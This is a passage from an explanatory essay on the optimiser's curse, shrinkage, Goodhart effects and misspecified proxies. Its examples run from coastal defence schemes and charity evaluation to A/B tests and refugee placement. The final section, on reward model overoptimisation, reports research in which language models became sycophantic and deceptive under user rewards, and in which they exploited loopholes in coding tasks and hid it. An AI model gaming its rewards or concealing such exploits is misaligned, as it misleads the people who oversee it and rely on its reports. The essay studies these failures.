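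An inflated expectation can do damage even when the choice is right. A council that expects 85 million euros from a scheme worth 30 million may borrow too much, or cancel another project to pay for it. The inflation also builds up over many small decisions. Gelman and two colleagues studied this in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler, using decision trees with a choice between two options at each of many branches. Suppose a region must choose between two equally good schemes for each of a hundred stretches of coast, and every estimate has an independent error bar of 5 million euros. Choosing the higher estimate each time overstates the value of a stretch by 0.56 × 5, or about 2.8 million, on average, and the value of the whole plan by about 280 million. Ordinary errors would mostly cancel in a sum of a hundred estimates, but these don't, because each choice favours overestimates.

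### Auctions and cost overruns

Economists knew about a close relative of the curse, called the winner's curse, long before 2006. Thaler (1988) credits its first discussion to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who wrote in 1971 about bidding for drilling rights. The rights to a tract of seabed are worth roughly the same to every company, but each has to estimate how much oil is there. If companies bid what they think the tract is worth, the one that overestimates it most will win and pay too much. Thaler suggests demonstrating this by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. Very probably, the average bid will be well below the value of the coins, because people dislike risk, but the winning bid will be above it.

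In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one item, whereas in the optimiser's curse one decision-maker estimates the values of many options. The mathematics is similar, and some researchers call both the "winner's curse". *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) applies that term to organisations that run a randomised experiment and then adopt the best-performing treatment.

Smith and Winkler took another part of the idea from Harrison and March, who wrote in 1984 about "postdecision surprise", the difference between the outcome of a decision and what the decision maker expected. A single bad surprise may be luck, but if surprises are bad on average over many decisions, something is wrong with the estimates or with the way people use them.

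Large projects often turn out worse than expected, and people usually blame the estimators. Promoters may understate costs to win approval, and planners may be too optimistic. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) tried to measure how much of the problem comes from such systematic bias and how much from selection. They used data on 5,610 decisions about transport projects between 2000 and 2014, each with 1 to 33 alternatives. They attributed only about 24 per cent of the $2.77 billion total cost overrun to systematic bias.

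This striking result depends on a statistical model. Nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost, so the researchers had to assume the general form of the distributions of true and estimated values and infer the missing costs. It is easier to accept their warning about a simpler method, that an analyst who compares estimates with results for completed projects alone will tend to overstate systematic bias, because those projects have already been through selection. A city that responded by punishing optimistic consultants could find that most of the overruns continued.

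### Searching without a list of options

Many choosers adjust one or more numbers instead of picking from a list. A floodgate can have any height within some range, and a computer program may have millions of adjustable numbers. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) studies decisions of this kind, where the chooser picks the setting that would have performed best on past data. The proof still applies, with b as the truly best setting. On average, the chosen setting's result on past data is at least as good as the best setting's true value, and the chosen setting's true value is no better than that.

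Suppose the ideal floodgate height varies independently from winter to winter around an unknown average, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and that each winter's loss is the square of the distance between the actual and ideal heights. With ten winters on record, the height that minimises the recorded loss is the average of the ten ideal heights. Its average loss will be about 360 on the record but about 440 in future winters, while the best possible height would average 400. The chosen height therefore looks 10 per cent better than the best possible height when it is actually 10 per cent worse.

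Adding adjustable numbers to a formula has much the same effect as adding options. Suppose the city uses a formula with five adjustable numbers to predict the ideal height from the weather, and fits it to the same ten winters. The recorded cost can fall to about 200, while the expected cost in new winters with similar weather rises to about 600. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and Iyengar and colleagues describe it as intimately related to the optimiser's curse. More data reduces the gap. With a thousand winters on record, the same formula would cost about 398 in those winters and 402 in new ones.

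Some programs select the highest estimate many times within one search. Q-learning, a common method in reinforcement learning, estimates the value of an action by adding the reward it brings to the highest estimate among the actions available next. If three next actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent error bars of 1, this step overestimates the value by 0.85 on average. The program then uses the inflated value to estimate the value of the preceding action, so the error can spread backwards through a sequence of decisions. A variant called double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates from different data and uses one to choose the next action and the other to value it.

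Other programs use gradient ascent, which doesn't compare whole options. The program starts from one setting and repeatedly makes the small change that raises its estimate fastest. Arbital points out that this is still a form of selection. The slope the program follows is the slope of the true value plus the slope of the error, and it climbs both. The figures for three or thirty options don't directly show how much disappointment to expect here, because nobody can say how many independent alternatives the program has in effect rejected.

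## Correcting an estimate by the width of its error bar

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with a prior before choosing. In a passage of their paper quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, they recommend ranking options by posterior mean, which is the value to expect from an option given both the prior and the estimate. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, calculating the posterior mean takes one line of arithmetic.

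### The formula

Suppose the true values of coastal schemes follow a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate V for one scheme has an error bar of σ. The probability that this scheme has a true value of μ depends on how common such values are and on how likely the estimate V would be if μ were the true value. It is proportional to the product

exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²)

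This product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak. At the peak (μ − m)/τ² equals (V − μ)/σ², and solving for μ gives

corrected value = m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because w is always between 0 and 1, so the correction moves the estimate towards the prior mean. If the error bar is much smaller than the spread of true values, w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the prior mean. This is the same formula we used to combine two studies of the fish nursery, now treating the prior as a study with estimate m and error bar τ.

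The city's engineers thought most coastal schemes were worth between 10 and 50 million euros, which suggests a prior mean of 30 million and a standard deviation of about 10 million. The levee has an estimate of 40 million and an error bar of 5 million, so w is 0.8 and the corrected value is 38 million. The mangroves have an estimate of 45 million and an error bar of 20 million, so w is 0.2 and the corrected value is 33 million. The levee is now ahead by 5 million. The corrected values have error bars of σ√w, or about 4.5 million for the levee and 8.9 million for the mangroves. The mangroves would stay ahead only if the prior standard deviation were above about 27 million.

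### Why the disappointment disappears

Suppose each option is worth either 8 or 12, with equal probability, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. An estimate of 14 can only come from an option worth 12, and an estimate of 6 only from an option worth 8. Options estimated at 10 are equally likely to be worth 8 or 12, so they average 10. If someone chooses the option with the higher estimate from a pair, that estimate averages 11.5, but the option's worth averages 10.75. Replacing estimates of 14 with 12 and estimates of 6 with 8 before choosing lowers the average estimate of the chosen option to 10.75, which matches its average worth.

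This correction doesn't depend on the number of options. An estimate of 14 is corrected to 12 whether the option beat one rival or two hundred. A longer list makes high estimates more common, but it doesn't change what any particular estimate implies about the option.

In the general case, an option's corrected value is by definition its expected true value given all the estimates. Because the choice depends only on those estimates, the expected true value of the chosen option is also its corrected value, and the average disappointment is zero. No other way of choosing from the same information does better on average than picking the highest corrected value, because that takes the highest expected value every time. Smith and Winkler describe the point as one of "proper conditioning". An unbiased estimate averages out to the true value when the true value is held fixed, but a chooser knows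 the estimates and not the true values.

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the correction only produces a new batch of estimates, which may suffer from the same problem. This is right to the extent that the prior or the error bars are wrong. In the example of the two hundred mangrove designs, which are all truly worth 30 million euros, the highest estimate averages about 85 million. A prior with a standard deviation of 10 million lowers that estimate to 41 million, which is still 11 million too high because the prior allows for differences in true value that don't exist.

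Statisticians have disagreed about whether selection calls for any further correction. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, credits Philip Dawid with first arguing in 1994 that it doesn't. The paper proves this for the case where each experiment tests a different change. Keeping only the experiments that pass a threshold multiplies the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule by the same factor, which cancels.

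The proof fails if a company tests one change many times and keeps only the successes. Suppose the change has a true effect of 1, each test has an error bar of 2, and the company discards every result below 3. The remaining results average about 4, however many there are. An analyst who averaged twenty-five of them would report an error bar of 0.4, so shrinkage would hardly lower the average.

### The ten options again

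The earlier ten-option example had five good options worth 10 each (error bar 2) and five bad ones worth −20 each (error bar 100). The highest estimate averaged about 12 among the good options and about 96 among the bad ones, so the option with the highest estimate overall was usually a bad one. The true values of all ten have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. The first row of the table uses these figures as the prior, and the other rows keep the mean but increase the standard deviation.

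| Prior standard deviation | Estimate of 96 (error bar 100) becomes | Estimate of 12 (error bar 2) becomes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −2.8 | 11.7 | good option |
| 30 | 3.3 | 11.9 | good option |
| 50 | 15.2 | 12.0 | bad option |
| 150 | 64.9 | 12.0 | bad option |

With the right prior, a bad option would need an estimate of more than 750 to win, over seven error bars above its true value. The chooser therefore gets a good option practically every time. The chooser is still slightly disappointed, because the winner's corrected value averages about 12 and the option is worth 10. The normal prior spreads the values smoothly around −5, although five of them are exactly 10.

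The estimates and error bars are the same in every row, so any change in the winner comes from the prior. The choice changes at a prior standard deviation of about 45, three times the true spread. An error bar that is too narrow distorts the correction in the same way as a prior that is too wide, because w depends only on the ratio of their widths. If the analyst had reported the error bar of 100 as 10, the estimate of 96 would have fallen only to 64.9 even with the right prior.

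### Learning the prior from past estimates

An analyst with records of many similar estimates can work out the prior from them, even if nobody ever learned the true values. This method is called empirical Bayes. The estimates vary partly because the options' true values differ and partly because the estimates contain errors. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is the sum of the two variances. Suppose the city has estimates for fifty earlier coastal schemes, each with an error bar of 20 million euros. They average 30 million, with a standard deviation of 22.4 million. The variance of the estimates is about 500, of which errors account for 20², or 400. That leaves 100 for the true values, which gives a prior standard deviation of 10 million.

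The variance of a sample of fifty estimates is typically off by about a fifth. Here that is 100, as much as the whole prior variance, so the true spread could easily be close to zero or as high as 14 million. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis deals with this by treating the prior's mean and spread as uncertain too. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman notes that his 2007 paper and Smith and Winkler's both took a hierarchical approach.

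The method may fail with only two estimates. Berman and colleagues' version for two options sets the prior variance to zero whenever errors alone could explain the gap between the estimates. It would move the estimates for the levee (40 million) and the mangroves (45 million) both to 42.5 million, leaving the council with a tie.

Past estimates also cannot reveal an error that they all share. If the consultants overvalued all fifty schemes by 10 million, the prior mean would be 10 million too high, and shrinkage would move new estimates towards the wrong figure. Only a comparison of the estimates with the schemes' actual results could reveal the error.

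In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved a surprising result about estimating three or more quantities with independent normal errors of the same size. A certain form of shrinkage has a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. The quantities don't have to be related, although the gain is small if they lie far from the point towards which the estimates shrink. The guarantee covers the total error, not the error for each quantity. Berman and colleagues describe empirical Bayes as the Bayesian analogue of the James–Stein method and warn that it can undervalue an option that is far better than the rest.

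### Nineteen versions of a chatbot

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied empirical Bayes to tests of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, a group of AI agents studied past conversations and proposed changes to the chatbot's instructions. The company tried up to three new versions at a time on randomly assigned users for about 48 hours. It adopted the version that most increased the share of users who came back the next day, if that version passed checks for safety and flattery. It tested nineteen new versions in all and adopted seven.

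From the nineteen estimates, the researchers inferred that the true effects had a mean of 1.02 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.88. The average error bar was 3.05, so w is about 0.28, and the correction leaves a typical estimate with little more than a quarter of its original distance from the mean. The winning version in the first round had a measured gain of 5.91 per cent with an error bar of 5.00, and the correction reduced the gain to 1.63 per cent. The fifth-round winner had a smaller measured gain, 5.12 per cent, but its corrected gain was larger, 2.56 per cent, because its error bar was only 2.43.

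Compounding the seven measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4 per cent. After correction, the total is 13.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.4 to 22.7. Only two of the seven gains were convincing on their own.

Much of the corrected total comes from the prior mean. Seven gains of 1.02 per cent would alone compound to about 7.4 per cent, and a prior centred on zero with the same spread would leave a total of just under 8 per cent. Nineteen estimates this noisy determine the mean only to within about 0.8 points, so zero cannot be ruled out. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their interval treats the fitted prior as known and so understates the uncertainty, but they consider the effect mild. That seems optimistic, given how much depends on the mean. Their simulation of the selection process gave a total of 11.1 per cent, but it drew its effects from the same prior. Retention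 across the whole product rose by 13.7 per cent over the period, but the researchers sensibly decline to count this as confirmation because the figure does not come from a controlled experiment.

Shrinkage corrects for noise in the retention figures, but not for the difference between returning to a chatbot and recovering from an illness. The researchers call retention a convenient proxy for outcomes that take too long to measure. One version in the fourth round had an acceptable retention figure, but an automated check classed 13.78 per cent of its messages as sycophantic, against 2.72 per cent for the version then in use. The company rejected it because of that check, which no adjustment to the retention estimate could have replaced.

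### Repeated experiments at Meta

Slingshot AI could not compare its corrected gains with the truth. Meta came closer, because it had repeated 167 experiments on new samples. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), the shorter first version of the Meta paper, uses the repeat results to judge three ways of estimating effects from the original results. The raw estimates differed from the repeat results by 1.280 thousandths on average. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this difference to 1.121, and a variant called hybrid shrinkage reduced it to 1.012, 21 per cent less than for the raw estimates. The repeat results are noisy too, so no correction could remove all of the difference.

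In these data, shrinkage made the estimates more accurate but hardly changed how often their uncertainty intervals were right. Intervals meant to be right 90 per cent of the time were right 92 per cent of the time for the raw estimates and 91 per cent for both kinds of shrinkage.

Hybrid shrinkage is a response to a weakness of the normal prior. If most changes to a website have tiny effects and a few have very large ones, a normal curve fitted to them makes the large effects look practically impossible, and shrinkage cuts them down along with the noise. In simulations with many extreme effects, Mudd and colleagues found that ordinary shrinkage could be less accurate than no correction. Their method therefore widens the prior for any estimate that lies far from the prior mean, and replaces the prior variance τ² with

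((V − m)² + τ²)/4

Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the prior standard deviation and the error bar are both 1. Ordinary shrinkage turns an estimate of 10 into 5, while hybrid shrinkage turns it into 9.6. Hybrid shrinkage corrects an estimate of 1 more heavily, giving 0.33 where ordinary shrinkage gives 0.5. In the simulations, the hybrid estimates were more accurate than the raw ones even when the prior mean was wrong or many effects were extreme. They also did better when a company launched changes based on two measures but estimated the effect on only one.

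The widened variance that protects large effects does not include the error bar σ, so an extreme estimate widens the prior even when noise could easily explain it. In the ten-option example, with the correct prior, hybrid shrinkage reduces the estimate of 96 to about 16 and the estimate of 12 to about 11.5, so the bad option wins again. Meta's experiments were all of roughly similar size, with about 940 units each, so they did not test this weakness severely. The method suits a company whose error bars are similar and whose occasional large effects are real, but it suits the city less well because the city's most speculative option also has by far the widest error bar.

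### Different purposes, different corrections

A council may want an accurate forecast of what its chosen scheme will deliver, so that it can set a budget. It may want to know how the estimate compares with the value of the best available scheme. Or it may only want to choose well. Berman and colleagues show how these aims are connected:

(estimate − value of the chosen option) − (estimate − value of the best option) = loss from not choosing the best option

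The disappointment in the earlier three-option example split in the same way. The researchers then compared corrections by simulating experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, running each setting 20,000 times. They found that no method was best for every purpose.

Cross-fitting was the most reliable way to remove bias from the forecast when the treatments were nearly equal. The analyst divides the data in two, picks the treatment that looks best in one half and estimates its value with the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. When one treatment was much better, the uncorrected estimate did best, because there was little bias to remove and the corrections only added noise.

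Taking the highest raw average from all the data was always the best way to choose. Methods that choose with half the data make more mistakes. For example, if one treatment is better by a fifth of the standard deviation between individuals and each group has fifty people, the chance of picking the worse treatment is about 16 per cent with all the data and 24 per cent with half.

This result depends on the design of the experiments. The groups were the same size, so the error bars were nearly equal and shrinkage was unlikely to change the ranking. The city's error bars differ by a factor of four, so correcting its estimates before choosing could still change the ranking.

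Shrinkage did well in a further simulation based on data from Optimizely, a commercial platform for testing websites. Each test had 5,700 visitors and between two and ten versions of a page, and 82 per cent of the versions had no real effect. Shrinkage had the lowest average squared error when there were few versions, but bootstrap corrections had a lower error as the number grew. These corrections repeat the selection on random resamples of the data to estimate how much selection inflates the result.

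### The dispute over charities

Disagreement about shrinkage is sharpest over the choice between charities, where donors have far less evidence from which to learn a prior than Meta has in its thousands of past experiments. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for discounting uncertain estimates. Some donors ranked charities by explicit expected-value formulas even if many of the inputs were guesses. Karnofsky called this a fundamental mistake because it gives a rough estimate the same weight as a well-grounded one. In a follow-up, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, GiveWell reported that it had since found serious flaws in a leading source of such estimates for aid programmes.

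Karnofsky also offered his argument as an answer to Pascal's mugging, in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*. In this puzzle, a stranger asks for a small payment and promises a benefit so large that paying has the higher expected value, even though the stranger is very unlikely to deliver. The shrinkage formula supports Karnofsky if the error bar grows along with the promise. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every estimate has an error bar as large as itself. An estimate of 1 then shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to 0.01, so beyond a certain point a larger promise is worth less.

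That conclusion depends on the normal curve. If charities differ by multiples, it makes more sense to apply the formula to the logarithms of their values. Suppose the prior standard deviation is a factor of about 3 and the error bar is a factor of 10. An estimate of 1,000 times the effectiveness of a typical charity then shrinks to about 4 times, and an estimate of a million times shrinks to about 16 times (these are medians, and the averages are somewhat higher). Both estimates are discounted heavily, but the larger one still counts for more. Karnofsky maintained that his basic point does not require a normal distribution. This is true of the preference for well-grounded estimates, but the stronger claim about extravagant promises depends on an assumption about how quickly high values become rare.

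In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Christian Smith accepted that the curse affects donors, including those who compare charities informally without numbers. But he objected that the Bayesian solution replaces the problem of judging an estimate with the problem of choosing a prior, which may be no easier. He argued that when people understand their uncertainty poorly, they seldom have a prior good enough for explicit calculation to beat a mixture of scepticism, further research, hunches and critical thinking. He pointed out that venture capitalists rarely use Bayesian calculations, even though they invest a great deal of money in very uncertain businesses.

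Defenders of the correction reply that a prior need not be perfect to help. They add that venture capitalists would presumably think in the same way if they only had to sort businesses into better and worse than average, so their habits reveal little about the optimiser's curse. The first reply can be made exact. Suppose the chooser assumes a prior mean of m and a prior standard deviation of t, while the true values actually lie at a typical (root-mean-square) distance D from m. The raw estimates have an average squared error of σ². The corrected ones have an average squared error of

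w²σ² + (1 − w)²D²

The left-hand term is the remaining noise, and the right-hand term is the real difference between options that the correction mistakenly removes. With w = t²/(t² + σ²), the corrected estimates are more accurate whenever D² < σ² + 2t².

For the mangroves, with an error bar of 20 million euros and an assumed prior standard deviation of 10 million, the correction improves accuracy as long as D is below about 24.5 million. The engineers could therefore have underestimated the variety of coastal schemes by more than half and still done better than if they had taken the estimate at face value. A prior that is centred in the right place but too wide always improves accuracy, if only slightly. Better accuracy may not lead to a better choice, though. In the bottom row of the ten-option table, the correction lowers the estimate from 96 to 65, which is closer to the true value of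 −20, but the bad option still ranks first.

The inequality holds on average over many options from the same population, and Christian Smith's objection is strongest where there is no such population. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a hypothetical case in which Karnofsky reads an analysis that gives astronomical expected value to reducing existential risk from AI. A prior based on ordinary charities would shrink that figure almost to nothing, but the two sides disagree about whether ordinary charities are the right comparison. The coastal prior has the same limitation. If a new kind of sea defence were worth 130 million euros and the consultants estimated it correctly, with an error bar of 20 million, the corrected estimate would be 50 million.

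A chooser without a settled prior can still test how much the choice depends on it. If the prior mean is 30 million, the levee beats the mangroves for any prior standard deviation below 27 million, so engineers who disagree about whether the standard deviation should be 10 or 20 million can still agree on the levee. If reasonable priors fall on both sides of the threshold, the chooser can average over them, which again requires judging how much weight each deserves.

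GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* raises a different doubt, which would remain even if everyone accepted the prior. Suppose someone adjusts a probability for uncertainty and then acts on the result like any other probability. They would make the same decision whether a 50 per cent chance was based on solid or shaky reasoning, but the essay holds that people should hesitate more when the reasoning is shaky. Shrinkage alone cannot produce that hesitation, because two options with the same corrected value rank equally however wide their remaining error bars.

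## What happens as the search widens, and how to limit it

Shrinkage adjusts the estimates for a fixed list of options, but a planner can usually make the list longer. The coastal city can ask for two thousand mangrove designs instead of two hundred, and a program can generate millions. A longer list is more likely to contain an excellent option, but also more likely to contain one whose estimate is badly wrong. Whether the extra search helps depends mostly on how common very large errors are compared with very high values.

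### When a longer list always helps

Suppose true values and errors are independent and both follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By the shrinkage formula, an option with a score of s is worth s/2 on average, so the option with the highest score is the best pick however long the list is. With 10 candidates, the highest score averages 2.2 and the pick is worth 1.1 on average. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3, so the pick's value and the gap between its score and its value both roughly double.

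Even if the errors depend on the values, expected value rises linearly with the score when score and value are positively correlated and jointly normal (every weighted sum of the two follows a normal curve). Searching further then loses the chooser nothing except the time and resources it takes, provided nobody uses the raw score to set a budget.

### When a few errors are enormous

Now suppose that each candidate has a 1 per cent chance of being a dud, with a true value of 0 and a score of 100. Every other candidate has a score equal to its true value, which is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the list contains even one dud, a dud will get the top score. With n candidates, the chance of having no dud is 0.99<sup>n</sup>.

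| Candidates | Chance that a dud wins | Average score of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 26% | 28 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 64 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 100 | almost 0 |

The average value is highest, at 1.53, when the list has about 22 candidates. If only one candidate in 10,000 were a dud, the best length would be about 900 and the average value about 2.9. The right amount of search therefore depends on how common duds are, and the chooser may never have seen one. At the lower rate, someone who carefully checked 1,000 candidates would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no duds.

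A chooser who knew how the errors arose could easily solve this problem by treating every score of 100 as worth 0 and taking the next best candidate. The harm comes from ranking candidates by raw score, or from shrinking the scores with a normal curve that doesn't account for such errors.

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied the general case in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. They treat the proxy as the sum of value and error, and ask what happens as the chooser demands ever higher scores. Suppose the error is independent of the value and has a heavy tail, so that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose also that the probability of a high value falls sufficiently faster than that. The expected value of an option that passes the threshold t then falls back to the average of all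 options:

E[value | value + error ≥ t] → E[value] as t → ∞

A very high score requires a very high value, a very large error or some of both. When large errors are much more common than high values, almost every very high score comes from a large error. If the errors are independent of the values, such a score is then almost no evidence about the value.

For example, the values might follow the same normal curve as before, while the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails. Half of the errors are between −1 and 1. On average, an option that scores between 2 and 3 is then worth about 0.7, one that scores 10 is worth about 0.2, and one that scores 100 is worth about 0.02. If the errors were normal with an error bar of 1, scores of 10 and 100 would imply average values of 5 and 50.

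The expected value falls only to the average because an independent error does not tend to favour bad options over ordinary ones. Thomas and Kwa chose the word "catastrophic" by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses a skill completely but does no worse than chance. But if options get their high scores at the expense of something valuable, the result can be far below average.

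### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law now means, more broadly, that a measure stops tracking its goal when people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, following an earlier list by Garrabrant.

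The regressional effect underlies the optimiser's curse, because selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the extremal effect, the highest scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. If someone used it to study wind damage, the relationship between its readings and the damage would change at the speeds that matter most.

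The causal effect arises when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and so breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching students anything. A planner who uses a map of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. The adversarial effect requires other people with goals of their own. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as a possible legend, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. In the city's case, a contractor who knows that the council compares wave heights behind trial strips could plant the strip in the calmest bay.

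An error bar based on past estimates describes the regressional effect well, because the noise in a new estimate resembles the noise in old ones, but it is a poor guide to the other three effects. For example, a wave gauge with ten years of reliable readings keeps its narrow error bar even if a contractor builds a small wall in front of it that makes new readings misleading.

### Proxies that leave something out

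*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) introduced the model behind the earlier example of happiness and beauty, in which the proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. The paper applies the model to a system that recommends online content. The system's designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can sum to at most 100, because attention and screen space are limited. Only revenue and engagement are easy enough to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise their sum.

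Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, while diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the features it counts, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four features stand at 5. The system then keeps shifting resources, and the total falls. If no feature can fall below 0, it finishes with 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect when the total starts to fall.

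Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such an outcome can be arbitrarily bad. They assume that more of any feature is always better and always uses more resources, and that the optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go. They also assume compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further gain in revenue then adds less value while the sacrifice it requires takes away more. Under these assumptions, for any level of true value, however low, the system will end up below it if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, whatever method of optimisation it uses.

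Neth disputes that compactness explains why proxies fail. The theorem applies only if an omitted feature can fall far enough, and beauty in the earlier example could not. Compactness also rules out every value function with a lower limit, but a proxy can clearly mislead people even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

In its place, Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 3, their total falls from 6 to 4.25. The condition requires only a ranking of outcomes, so it can apply even if nobody can put numbers on them. Like the original theorem, it covers only where the optimisation ends, not how soon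 the harm begins.

In the same example, maximising happiness alone falls 2.39 short of the best possible total, so a usable measure of beauty would be worth up to that much to the chooser.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding constant all the features that the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a true gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when the set of features is large and partly unknown. They also suggest revising the proxy regularly so that it counts the features people currently care about most. Neth objects that this requires measuring the features that were hard to measure in the first place. A less demanding policy is to stop optimising as soon as true value begins to fall. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but people may notice the harm too late if it is delayed or hidden by other events.

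### Accurate models and illusory gains

A model can include every relevant feature and still mislead an optimiser. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study a common procedure in which researchers fit a model to past data, use it to find a better policy, and then use a model to estimate how much better the policy is. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* over ten years that reported gains from decisions optimised in this general way, and 53 of them used a model to estimate the gains.

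Their simplest example can be applied to mangroves. Suppose the benefit of a mangrove belt rises steadily with planting density to 100 at 99 per cent of the maximum density, then drops to 0 at the maximum because the trees choke one another. Researchers plant at random densities, collect unlimited data and fit a straight line that starts from zero. The line fits very well, with a typical error of about 6. But because it never turns down, its predicted benefit is highest at the maximum density, where the prediction is 99.5 and the true benefit is 0.

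Splitting the data removes the bias that comes from selecting noise, but not this error, because both halves give the same wrong line. In general, the predicted benefit of a policy equals its true benefit plus the model's average error on the decisions the policy recommends. The usual tests measure the model's error on past decisions, and only 1 per cent of those lay in the region where the line fails. Bastani and colleagues count this model as calibrated because it is so accurate overall. Testing calibration only at the highest densities would expose the fault, but researchers would have to know to look there.

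The line is misspecified because no straight line can describe a benefit that rises and then falls. Bastani and colleagues show that a model of the right form can also fail if researchers regularise it, pulling its coefficients towards zero to prevent overfitting. Suppose that almost all refugees in a country's records settled in city B rather than city A, and that their chances of work depended on their education but not on the city. The records then barely distinguish the general effect of education from any extra effect it has in city B, and regularisation splits the estimated effect equally between the two. The model's predictions therefore favour sending better-educated people to B and others to A, with a predicted gain of about a fifth of the effect of one standard deviation of education, although the true gain is zero. This error would disappear with enough data, but a model can pass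 the usual tests with far less.

Agencies in several countries have used algorithms to decide where refugees should settle, and published estimates put the gain in employment at 22 to 75 per cent. Bastani and colleagues simulated 33,000 past refugees and 43 locations, using published statistics from the United States, but designed the simulation so that no way of assigning people could raise the overall employment rate. The published method, which uses a family of decision trees, still produced estimated gains of about 60 per cent. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains, although their ranking changed in other versions of the simulation.

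As Bastani and colleagues note, this does not show that the real programmes failed. After they shared their criticism privately, one of the original teams produced new estimates that do not rely on a model to fill in missing outcomes. These estimates use only the people whose actual location happens to match the recommended one, and give more weight to matches that were unlikely. They are unbiased if researchers know how likely people were to go to each place, but they are very noisy. With 43 locations of equal size, only about 23 people in a test group of 1,000 would match. A researcher may therefore have to choose between a precise estimate that is wrong and an unbiased one that is too noisy to reveal the error.

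### Over-optimised reward models

The same problem affects reward models. A language model can generate thousands of answers to a question, and the poor answers that rank highest are the ones the reward model overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers it had labelled, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and recorded how the gold score changed.

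Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised language model and the original one. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. For best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, the usual formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n. That gives 1.4 for ten answers and 3.6 for a hundred. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score closely followed two curves:

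best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising. Larger reward models and more training data made the peak higher. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score returns to its starting level at twice the distance of the peak, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at ten answers, all the benefit would be gone at about 740 answers.

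The gold standard was a model, so the curves show how far one model's judgement departs from another's, and people might disagree with both. Later evidence is mostly about how models behave. Neth cites research from 2024 and 2025 on language models that became sycophantic and deceptive because users rewarded that behaviour, and a 2025 study in which models exploited loopholes in coding and problem-solving tasks and hid that they had done so. The rewards in these studies were more realistic than a simulated judge's, but the results do not show when further optimisation starts to do harm.

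### Picking at random from the top fraction

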